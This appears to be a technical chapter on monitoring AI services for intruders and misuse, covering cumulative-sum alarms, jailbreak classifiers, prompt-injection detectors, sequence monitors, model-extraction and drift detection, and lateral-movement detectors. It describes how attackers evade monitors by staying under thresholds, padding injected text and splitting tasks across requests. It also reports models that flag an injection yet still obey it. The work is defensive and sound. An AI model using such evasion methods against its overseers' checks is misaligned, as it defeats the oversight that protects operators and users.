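The oldest method of monitoring a measurement over time is a control chart that raises an alarm when a single reading falls outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that this is simple but slow to detect small changes, because it ignores earlier readings. In the 1950s the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the excesses instead. Page's cumulative sum can be written as:

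S(t) = max(0, S(t-1) + x(t) - m - k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h

Here x(t) is the number of documents that the account opens on day t, and m is its normal daily mean. The allowance k is the daily excess that the operator is willing to ignore. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it, so months of light use don't offset an intruder's later activity. SAS, a maker of statistical software, calls k the reference value and h the decision interval in its *XCHART Statement* documentation.

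Suppose an account opens an average of 20 documents a day, with k = 5 and h = 40. The sum grows only on days when the account opens more than 25 documents, so it stays at zero on a normal day. If an intruder raises the total to 40 a day, the sum grows by 15 daily and triggers an alarm on day three, when it reaches 45. A single-day limit of 50 would miss this. If the intruder raises the total only to 24, the sum stays at zero and never triggers an alarm.

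| Documents opened each day | Daily change in the sum | Alarm | Extra documents taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +15 | Day 3 | 60 |
| 30 | +5 | Day 9 | 90 |
| 26 | +1 | Day 41 | 246 |
| 24 | None, as the sum stays at zero | Never | 4 more every day, without limit |

An intruder who steals more slowly thus takes more documents before the alarm goes off. At 24 a day, the intruder would take 1,000 extra documents in 250 working days. The operator could lower the allowance, k, to catch this, but daily counts vary, and a few busy days before the end of a quarter would then set off the alarm. Because of this variation, an account averaging 24 a day might also eventually trigger the alarm by chance, as might an honest employee's.

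Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the general form of the method, in which the sum adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each reading. This logarithm tends to be negative before the change and positive after it, so the sum drifts down until the change and then climbs. If the counts follow a bell curve and the change shifts only their mean, this reduces to the formula above, apart from a scaling factor, with the allowance k equal to half the rise. An allowance of 5 is therefore best suited to detecting a rise of 10, from 20 documents to 30.

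Mathematicians have proved that the cumulative sum has the shortest worst-case average detection delay of any method with the same false-alarm rate. But the proof assumes that readings are independent and that the operator knows their distribution both before and after the change. An employee's document counts depend on deadlines and holidays, and nobody knows in advance how much an intruder will take.

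The mean can also change. Systems such as NIDES have to keep updating their profiles because people change jobs and habits. If the operator recalculates m every month and the intruder opens four more documents a day each month, each new mean includes the latest increase. After six months the account is opening 44 documents a day, and the sum has never risen above zero. One safeguard is to also compare the account with an older baseline, or with the accounts of colleagues who do similar work.

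An intruder remains active while a company waits for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond, because acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are few, and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. For an assistant that can email contracts, a company might watch a slow rise in reading for days but stop a suspicious outgoing message immediately.

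### Why shared credentials destroy attribution

All these methods require a log that distinguishes one subject from another. Suppose 200 of the company's programs use the same key to reach the document store, and the log shows 500 contracts fetched with that key overnight. The entries would look identical whichever program made the requests, so they are equally likely under each of the 200 explanations and, by Bayes' rule, cannot favour any of them. If every program was equally suspect beforehand, each still has a 0.5% probability of being responsible, however many such entries the log contains.

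Other records may narrow the search. If the log includes a network address and only eight of the programs run on the server at that address, investigators have eight programs left to check. But programs often run in the cloud behind a shared address, in which case all 200 remain possible sources. An outsider may also have copied the key, which is easier when 200 programs store it. If each program had its own key, the same log entry would identify a single key, and investigators could start by checking whether that program was faulty or someone had stolen its key.

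Sharing a credential also makes an intrusion harder to notice. Suppose each program normally opens 20 documents a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 5. A jump to 40 in one program is four standard deviations, which is very obvious. If 200 independent programs share a credential, their combined total is normally 4,000 a day with a standard deviation of about 71, so the same 20 extra documents are less than a third of a standard deviation. A cumulative sum could in theory still detect the change, but it would need weeks or months instead of about a day.

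Finally, the company can't revoke the key without stopping all 200 programs, so it may hesitate to act on an alert that has a one-in-three chance of being right. This problem arose in practice with OpenAI's shared credential in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Unknown base rates and attackers who adapt

The numbers in the formulas have to be estimated from data. An operator can measure the false alarm rate fairly easily by running a detector for a month and counting the alerts, since nearly all sessions are harmless. The base rate is much harder to measure, because the operator knows only about the intrusions it has found. Dividing the number found by the catch rate would give an estimate of the total, but the catch rate comes from tests with known attacks, which may not resemble the ones the operator missed.

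Axelsson called the probabilities in the original argument "subjective" and wanted future researchers to measure them. About 25 years later, Abbasi and colleagues still described the share of hijacked agent sessions as unknown, and they chose the lowest rate in their main comparison, 1%, because of the size of their test data. The reliability of an alert depends heavily on this share. With both signals in the illustration, an alert is right 31% of the time if one session in 100,000 is malicious, 82% if ten in 100,000 are, and about 4% if one in a million is. The benefit of adding the access signal is more certain than these percentages, because the signal multiplies the odds that an alert is right by 500 whatever the base rate, as long as the two signals are independent.

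Bayes' rule also assumes a fixed catch rate, but an intruder can try to reduce it. An intruder who knows that the company watches for new devices might install malware on the employee's own laptop and work from there. If the access signal then appeared in 10% of intrusions instead of 50%, requiring both signals would catch only 9% of intrusions, and the share of alerts that are correct would drop from 31% to about 8%. The theory behind the cumulative sum also doesn't account for an intruder who knows k and stays just below it.

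Evaluations seldom test detectors against attackers who adapt to them. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, and only one included such attackers. In their own experiment, adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut one detector's catch rate from 77% to 3%, though they did not check whether the longer text would still have hijacked the agent.

Adapting makes the intruder's work harder or slower. Getting malware onto a laptop is harder than getting a stolen password, and the malware can leave traces. An intruder who stays under the cumulative sum's allowance can take at most five extra documents a day on average, so taking 10,000 contracts would require 2,000 working days, or about eight years, unless the operator keeps raising the baseline.

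## Experiments on monitoring inputs, outputs and actions

The worked example of 100,000 sessions a day used invented catch and false alarm rates. Researchers can measure both rates in controlled experiments because they plant the attacks themselves and know which events are harmless. They have tested monitors on prompts and answers, retrieved documents, sequences of actions and long runs of queries. Most of these monitors do well against the kind of attack their developers had in mind, but many do badly against other kinds.

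### Classifiers on prompts and responses

The best-documented example is a set of classifiers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These classifiers are separate models that sort text into harmful and harmless. They detect misuse, mainly requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training to refuse). They would not detect someone using a stolen password to read contracts, but tests of them show what a well-funded effort to monitor content can achieve.

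*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. One scores the prompt. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If either score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange, even mid-sentence. To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a language model generate examples of both. They then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.

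Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets all the questions answered. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody found one that drew out even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The system also had a fault outside the classifiers, which let it keep sending up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer.

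A second version used smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless text. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of automated jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

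Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants got past at least one of the eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a technique that Anthropic judged to be universal. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, but suggests that in real use it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger them and investigate those users more carefully. That requires a log that connects each flag to an account.

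Further testing by Anthropic found attacks that the two separate classifiers missed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the pair, so they put a filter that needs less compute in front of it.

In the final system, this filter is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes. These numbers exist anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing, though only someone who runs the model can read them. The system smooths the probe's score over successive tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the smoothed score is high, the exchange goes to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

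final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system refuses only when the final score is high, so the probe can raise many false alarms without disrupting users. It passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier. The combination also caught more attacks than either part alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. As with access records, a second signal adds more when its errors differ from those of the first.

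The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
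| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost fell greatly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The evidence on robustness is weaker because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the last design were as vulnerable as the one above it in the table, 198,000 attempts would still yield at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the last design in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

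Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the earlier design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, and against that figure the drop is about a third. The 0.05% is also a share of all queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, some of which may have been harmful. At that rate, a service with 100,000 queries a day would refuse about 50 of them, but the figure does not show how many of those 50 were harmless.

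The threshold is a policy choice, and Anthropic has changed it substantially for newer models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on many requests that it knew were probably harmless. At launch, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This result is only weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new techniques.

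Google has also tested probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) confirms that they use far less compute than a language model monitor. But probes trained on short inputs failed to generalize to long ones, and training on long inputs took more than ten times as much compute for similar results. A probe could therefore lose much of its protective value if an operator's employees start pasting whole contracts into the assistant.

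### Detectors of prompt injection

An injection detector scans what a tool returns to an agent, such as a web page, an email or a database record, before the agent sees it. It is usually a small classifier that gives the text a score. If the score is too high, the system drops the text or stops the task for a person to review. A false alarm can therefore prevent the agent from finishing by withholding a document it needs.

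Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen such detectors. To get text that was certainly harmless, Liu replayed the tool calls that solve each task in two simulated agent environments, with no attacker or language model involved. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls, and labelled every result that had changed as injected. The study also used BIPIA, an older benchmark with attacks hidden in emails, tables and programming answers.

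The table shows six of the detectors, with their false alarms at their normal settings. For the catch rates, Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1% of harmless text.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
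| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.7% |

An AgentDojo task involves about 3.5 tool results on average, so a 30% false alarm rate per result can block more than two thirds of tasks. Many of the false alarms are on routine text. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a banking tool's confirmation that it had updated a password. Formatting is part of the cause. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and left only the values, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20% to under 7%.

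PIGuard looks excellent on BIPIA and almost useless on AgentDojo because of its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. The data also contained most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool results. This did not help PIGuard, which caught 52% of the attacks that were in its training data and 56% of those that were not. Horizon-Labs's training data shared no text with any of the benchmarks, but it did include documents and tool responses with planted instructions. A company should therefore test a detector on its own assistant's tool results and be suspicious of a high score on a public benchmark.

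*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found similar instability when it fixed each detector's threshold and changed the type of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97% across detectors and attack types. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 22% of one kind of indirect attack and 69% of another, while flagging 14.5% of harmless text.

A larger model can act as the judge instead. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request and each tool result, and asked whether the result was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. They caught 54% to 78% of the attacks in the two agent environments, a lower rate than the best small detectors, and each check required running a model with seven or eight billion parameters. Both approaches generally did poorly on injections that ask for an unrelated task. The exception was PIGuard, which caught 93% of these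 after training on BIPIA, while the next best detector caught 39%.

All of Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would lower its catch rate further.

A model may recognize a planted instruction as an attack when used as a detector, yet still obey it when acting as an agent. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on web pages in both roles. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged that instruction as an attack in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on about 2%. A flag is useful only if something outside the agent acts on it, for example by removing the page before the agent reads it. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest false alarm rate of the frontier models, rejected about 4% to 5% of harmless pages.

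### Monitors that judge a whole sequence

In a decomposition attack, the attacker spreads a harmful task over many requests that each look ordinary. Someone signed in as the sales employee might ask for the company's largest customers, then their renewal dates, then the discounts each has received, and finally a draft of an introductory email from a rival supplier. A monitor that reads one message at a time may miss the attack.

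Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts to test monitors on both decomposition attacks and prompt injection. Their monitors are mostly language models that read the transcript as it grows and rate how suspicious it is from 1 to 10. If the score reaches a threshold, the system blocks the conversation. The researchers measured how many attacks each monitor caught while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

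The researchers also measured when the monitor flagged attacks. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would be too late to stop the theft. The researchers therefore counted a flag as well timed only if it fell between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the attack.

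| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition attacks flagged | Flagged at the right time | Injection attacks flagged | Flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; intent of the requests | 96% | 17% | Over the false alarm limit | – |
| Whole conversation; the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
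| Suspicious passages picked out by a first model; the agent's action | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Judging the agent's actions worked for both threats, while judging the requests worked only for decomposition. This is partly due to the test's design. The harmless injection transcripts still contain the planted instruction, but the agent ignores it. A monitor that reacts to the instruction will therefore flag both the harmful and harmless versions, and the false alarm rate of the second monitor in the table never fell below 63% on the harmless ones. Whether that is a fault depends on what the operator wants to know. A company might well want an alert that a supplier's PDF contains an attack, even if its assistant ignored it.

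The poor timing on decomposition attacks comes almost entirely from flags that were too early. Many were only slightly early, since allowing four extra messages before the window raised the well-timed share by 14 to 27 percentage points. But with most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused a harmful request at once. These flags might help an operator find would-be misusers, but they would waste analysts' time if the goal were to stop harmful actions.

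These figures are probably optimistic. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they chose them on separate data, the share of decomposition attacks with a well-timed alarm fell by about 12 points on average. One language model also wrote every agent message and simulated every tool. A 10% false alarm limit is generous, because it would allow about 10,000 false alarms a day at 100,000 sessions a day. The monitors need at least one extra model call for every message the agent writes, and the monitor that first picks out passages needs two. Monitors run on the researchers' own machines also averaged five ratings for each score.

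### Detecting attempts to copy a model

Someone who copies a model through its answers has to send many queries, and each one may look like an ordinary user's. Detectors therefore examine how the queries relate to one another. *PRADA* (2018), an early and influential detector, was presented at a security conference in 2019 and tested on models that recognise images.

PRADA keeps a record for each client. When a new image arrives, PRADA calculates its distance from the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. Distances between ordinary images tend to follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time mixed natural images with artificial ones, which they spaced at regular intervals to learn as much as possible from each answer. The artificial images left spikes in the curve. Once it has 100 distances, PRADA runs a standard test of how well they fit a bell curve and raises an alarm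 if the fit is too poor.

On a model that recognizes handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. It was less reliable on a model that recognizes road signs. It missed one attack unless the researchers raised the threshold, and the higher threshold caused many false alarms when a client sent successive pictures of the same sign, as an approaching car would. PRADA needed only about 30 megabytes of memory for a client that had sent 6,000 road-sign images. An attacker who knew how PRADA worked could evade it by sending several times as many queries.

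Attackers also changed their methods. *D-ADD* (2025) shows that PRADA is insensitive to later attacks that use ready-made images to copy a model's behavior. PRADA does even worse on text. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) ran it on queries to language models in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 52% of the harmless users and 49% of the attackers.

Their own detector compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries with past queries that the operator believes to be harmless. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can calculate how similar any two queries are. It then computes a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is:

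average similarity within the old queries + average similarity within the new queries - 2 × average similarity between old and new

If both groups come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the new batch has a different mix of subjects, its queries resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones, and the result rises. The operator can set the threshold without examples of attacks, by comparing harmless batches with one another and choosing a value that only 5% of these comparisons exceed.

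Across fourteen pairings of attack queries with normal ones, the detector flagged 0.3% of harmless batches and every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 94% of batches with 10% attack queries and 59% of those with 5%. In a smaller comparison of batch sizes, all with 5% attack queries, it caught 74% of batches of 1,500 queries but only about 1% of batches of 100.

Sorting queries by account before testing them would help. If an attacker sends 75 of the 1,500 queries in a mixed batch, 5% of the batch is attack traffic. If the operator instead waits until that account has sent 1,500 queries of its own, the whole batch is attack traffic, which the detector always caught in these tests. Sorting fails if the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts, or if 200 programs share one key. The detector also flags a batch without identifying the suspicious queries, so after an alarm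 on mixed traffic the operator still has to find the responsible account.

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who chose their queries to avoid detection. For batches in which 5% of the queries were attacks, this lowered the catch rate from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. The detector is more vulnerable to attack queries in its baseline of supposedly harmless ones. When 1% of the baseline came from an attacker, the catch rate for the same batches roughly halved. When 5% did, the detector caught almost none of them and flagged 63% of harmless batches. A slow attack that began before the operator collected the baseline could therefore go undetected.

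### Drift without correct answers

Liu and colleagues' detector is a drift test applied to security. The simplest way to detect drift would be to check whether a system's mistakes become more frequent, but an operator rarely knows the correct answers in time. Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express note in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) that most research assumes the correct answers arrive immediately. For an assistant that summarises contracts, they may never arrive, because nobody checks most of the summaries.

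The alternative is to monitor quantities that can be measured without checking whether answers are correct, such as topics, the length of answers, the share of refusals or the number of tool calls per request. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) lists three established methods that can work this way, including the cumulative sum. Other methods track a model's error rate, which requires knowing the correct answers. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) instead counts the inputs that are hard to classify because they fall close to the line between two classes. If there are more of these than usual, the inputs have probably changed.

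A common measure for shares is the population stability index. The operator divides the data into categories and computes:

PSI = sum of (p - q) × ln(p / q)

Here p is a category's share in the earlier period, q is its share in the later one, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that in the earlier period 50% of requests to the sales assistant were about contracts, 30% about emails and 20% about prices, and that in the later period the shares were 40%, 30% and 30%.

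| Topic | Before (p) | Now (q) | (p - q) × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 50% | 40% | 0.10 × 0.223 = 0.022 |
| Emails | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Prices | 20% | 30% | -0.10 × -0.405 = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

Prices and contracts both moved by ten points, but prices contribute almost twice as much to the index because their change is larger relative to where they started. The index can never be negative, and swapping the two periods doesn't change it.

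Practitioners often treat an index below 0.1 as small and one above 0.25 as large, regardless of how much data they have. But when nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of about (k - 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where k is the number of categories and n and m are the numbers of requests in the two periods. With three topics and 50 requests in each period, this average is 0.08, so an index of 0.063 would not be evidence of a change. With 10,000 requests in each period, the average is 0.0004, so an index of 0.063 would indicate a real change even though it is below 0.1.

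Even a real change can have many explanations. An attacker with a stolen key might be asking the extra questions about prices to collect the price list, the finance department might have started using the assistant, or the provider might have updated the model and employees found that it now answers pricing questions well. The index is 0.063 in each case. To tell them apart, the operator can split the same data by account, department and model version. If the whole increase comes from one key, theft is a serious possibility. If it began for everyone on the day of an update, the update is the more likely cause.

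An index for the whole company is of little use for detecting a single intruder. Suppose an intruder adds 100 questions about prices to a week in which employees make 10,000 requests in the original proportions. The index would be about 0.0004, which is what chance alone would produce. Calculating the index for each account would make the intruder's questions stand out more, but the index for an account that makes 50 requests a week has the much larger chance variation described above.

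*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a study of attacks in network traffic, formally defines a data stream as drifting if the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent. It also quotes a definition of a "valid" drift detector, which must eventually raise alarms more often on streams that drift than on streams that do not. A detector that raised alarms on 41% of drifting streams and 40% of the others could meet that definition.

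### Real traffic, real base rates and the person typing

Most of these experiments used traffic that researchers had simulated or assembled from public data. Real tool results are messier than the records in Liu's two environments. Formatting alone changed the false alarm rate threefold in one test, so the published rates may not hold elsewhere. Anthropic's month of production traffic avoids this problem, but nobody knows how many harmful exchanges it contained, so it can provide a refusal rate but not a catch rate. Reports on monitors in live use generally lack a catch rate too.

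The test sets are also too small to measure the low false alarm rates needed when intrusions are rare. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless results from AgentDojo, which is statistically consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 0.9%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags fewer than one in 100,000 harmless results, researchers would have to run it on about 300,000 of them without a false alarm. Researchers also can't use a test set to determine how often a company's assistant will encounter an attack.

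Larger and more realistic tests could reduce both problems, but they would not reveal who is using an account. The prompt classifiers, injection detectors and sequence monitors in these experiments use only the text of the exchange or the model's computations while handling it. Liu, Guo and Dong's detector also uses only the text of queries, though they suggest adding timestamps and account data. If an intruder sends a request that the sales employee might have sent herself, it therefore gets the same score as hers would, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

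## Experiments on finding intruders in access records

Researchers have also built detectors that search access records for intruders without reading prompts or answers. Many look for lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first machine or account they entered to others. Most of the tests were on ordinary company networks, so the results apply only indirectly to AI services.

### How logs become ranked alerts

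The detectors differ a good deal in detail, but most follow some version of these steps:

1. Join the logs. A sign-in log shows which account connected, a device inventory shows who owns the laptop, and an application log shows what the account opened. Shared identifiers, such as account names, connect the entries.
2. Build a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. The points are accounts, machines or documents, and each login or file access links two of them.
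3. Learn the usual links from a period that the operator believes was free of attacks.
4. Score each new link by how unexpected it is.
5. Connect suspicious links into a path or cluster, because an intruder often makes several moves from one starting point.
6. Rank the results, and give analysts as many as they have time to check.

For the scoring step, Larroche (2025), in *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model*, uses a model that estimates how likely each link is, given earlier ones. The score is:

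score = -ln(the smaller of P(destination given source) and P(source given destination))

Suppose the sales employee's laptop connects to two servers for the first time. If the smaller probability is 1 in 50 for a contract archive and 1 in 20,000 for the payroll database, the scores are 3.9 and 9.9. Links that already appear in the comparison period score zero. Larroche then looks for connected groups of high-scoring links, because harmless oddities tend to be scattered across the network. *CyberGFM* (2026) instead treats walks through the graph as sentences and trains a language-style model to fill in missing words.

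### Hopper's rule for a change of credentials

*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) tested a detector on 15 months of logins between internal machines at Dropbox, a file storage company. The data cover 784 million successful logins by 634 accounts on 2,327 machines. Each record gives the time, the account and the two machines. It also shows whether each machine is a server or a client, such as a laptop, and who owns each client. Most of the logins were print jobs, automatic synchronisation and other routine traffic. Filtering these out left 3.5 million, or about 4,100 on a typical day.

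Even in the filtered data, alerting on every link that was new in recent history would have produced more than 24,000 alerts, about 1,600 a month. Staff create new links when they cover for colleagues, come back from long holidays or repair machines they rarely touch. Hopper therefore looks for paths where a person switches to credentials that are not their own and reaches a machine they have not used in the past 30 days. It treats the lack of recent use as a sign that the person has no right to use the machine. The reasoning is that intruders move around because the first account they steal cannot reach what they want.

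A login record does not show who started the chain of logins, so Hopper infers it. For each login, Hopper finds logins that reached the machine it came from in the previous 24 hours, which is the longest session Dropbox allows, and then repeats the search from those. If the earliest login came from a laptop, Hopper treats the laptop's owner as the person responsible, whatever account name the login used.

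Suppose an intruder controls the sales employee's laptop and makes three logins:

| Login | Time | From | To | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Her laptop | Reporting server | Hers |
| 2 | 11:30 | Reporting server | File server | An administrator's |
| 3 | 12:10 | File server | Server that manages passwords | The same administrator's |

On their own, logins 2 and 3 look like an administrator at work. Hopper traces login 3 back to login 2 and then to login 1, which came from her laptop. She is therefore the person responsible, and the credentials change at login 2.

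If the administrator had not used the reporting server in the previous 24 hours, she could not have started login 2 from there in a normal session. Hopper would classify this as a clear switch. It would raise an alert at 11:30, before the intruder reached the password server, because the administrator has never used the file server.

If the administrator had logged in to the reporting server at 09:00, there would be two possible histories, one of them innocent. Hopper then scores the suspicious history using three counts from the past 30 days:

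- the number of days on which the rarest link before the switch occurred
- the number of days on which the rarest link from the switch onwards occurred
- the number of days on which any path connected the first machine to the last

For each count, Hopper calculates the share of past paths that are no rarer than this one, then multiplies the three shares. If the shares are 90%, 98% and 99%, the score is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.87. With a budget of five alerts a day, Hopper raises an alert if this score at least equals the lowest score among the 150 most suspicious paths of the past 30 days.

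### What Hopper caught and missed

Dropbox's red team, which attacks the company's own systems as a test, carried out one real attack during the study. Ho and colleagues simulated 326 more by adding invented logins to the real records. They picked 50 employees at random as the first victims. The simulated attackers collected the credentials of people who had recently used each machine they reached. Some spread as widely as they could, like ransomware, some explored until they reached a machine the first victim couldn't access, and others headed for a high-value server. Many also followed rules that made them harder to notice.

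| Restriction on the attacker's moves | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| None | 113 of 122 |
| Only links that legitimate users had used before | 37 of 41 |
| Only credentials whose owner had recently been active on the machine (includes the red team's attack) | 121 of 123 |
| Both restrictions | 38 of 41 |
| Total | 309 of 327 (94.5%) |

Hopper also raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, or about nine a day. SAL, an earlier detector that evaluates each login separately, raised almost 28,000 to catch as many attacks. Hopper ranked the red team's attack as the most suspicious path that day. But Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement during those 13 months, so the alerts would have led analysts to the red team's exercise but not to any known intruder.

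The simulated attacks probably overstate how well Hopper detects intruders, because the simulator and the detector were built around the same idea, that attackers collect new credentials to reach new machines. Dropbox also restricts each employee's access fairly tightly, whereas in a company where most staff can open most things, an intruder may never need a second account. The intruder who signs in as the sales employee and asks the assistant for contracts she is allowed to read doesn't need one either, so Hopper would classify that activity as benign, however many contracts the intruder took.

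Nine of the attacks that Hopper missed in the first row of the table are the most useful result for judging access visibility, because each miss involved a record that listed the wrong owner for a machine or mislabeled a client or server. When Ho and colleagues substituted the correct details from other Dropbox sources, Hopper caught all nine, which would raise its detection rate to 97.2%. The logins were the same in both tests, so the improvement came entirely from better information about the machines and their owners. The other nine misses were stealthy attacks along well-used links, and Hopper could have caught those with a budget of 11 alerts a day instead of five.

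Gaps in the records also caused false alarms. About 920, a quarter of the total, came from administrators setting up laptops at a remote office that Hopper's filters did not cover. An up-to-date list of the networks used for this work could have prevented many of them.

### The Los Alamos logins

Few researchers can get data like Dropbox's, so many use Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events*. This public dataset covers 58 days on the laboratory's internal network, with 12,425 users, 17,684 computers and about 1.6 billion events. It includes logins, programs starting and stopping, network traffic and lookups of computer names. A separate file lists the time, account, source computer and destination computer of each login by a red team.

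In *EULER*, King and Huang tested a graph-learning detector on these logins. They divided the log into half-hour snapshots, each a graph of which computers had logged in to which. One neural network summarises each computer's position in the graph as a list of 16 numbers, and another carries information from one snapshot to the next. To estimate how likely a login between two computers is, the detector multiplies their lists number by number and adds up the results. They trained the detector only on activity from before the red team's first login.

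One version of the detector caught 86% of the malicious links and flagged 0.57% of the harmless ones. Because malicious links were rare, only about one alert in 185 was correct. A simple rule that flagged every link absent from the training data caught 72% but flagged 4.4% of harmless links. The other 28% of malicious links had already appeared in normal use, so a detector that only looks for new links cannot find them. King and Huang concede their false alarm rates are too high for the detector to work alone, although some of the false alarms may be malicious activity missing from the red team's list.

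The results look much worse under stricter conditions. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026) notes that EULER's test kept only logins that used NTLM, an older Windows protocol. The red team happened to use NTLM, but a defender could not have known that beforehand. Larroche included all remote logins and counted each one separately, which left 702 malicious events among 370 million.

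| Detector | Average precision, original study | Average precision, re-test | AUC, original study | AUC, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EULER | 5.23% | 0.02% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| Argus, a newer detector | 32.27% | 0.09% | 99.8% | 98.4% |

Average precision is the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over all possible catch rates. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen malicious event a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it stayed close to 100% while average precision fell sharply.

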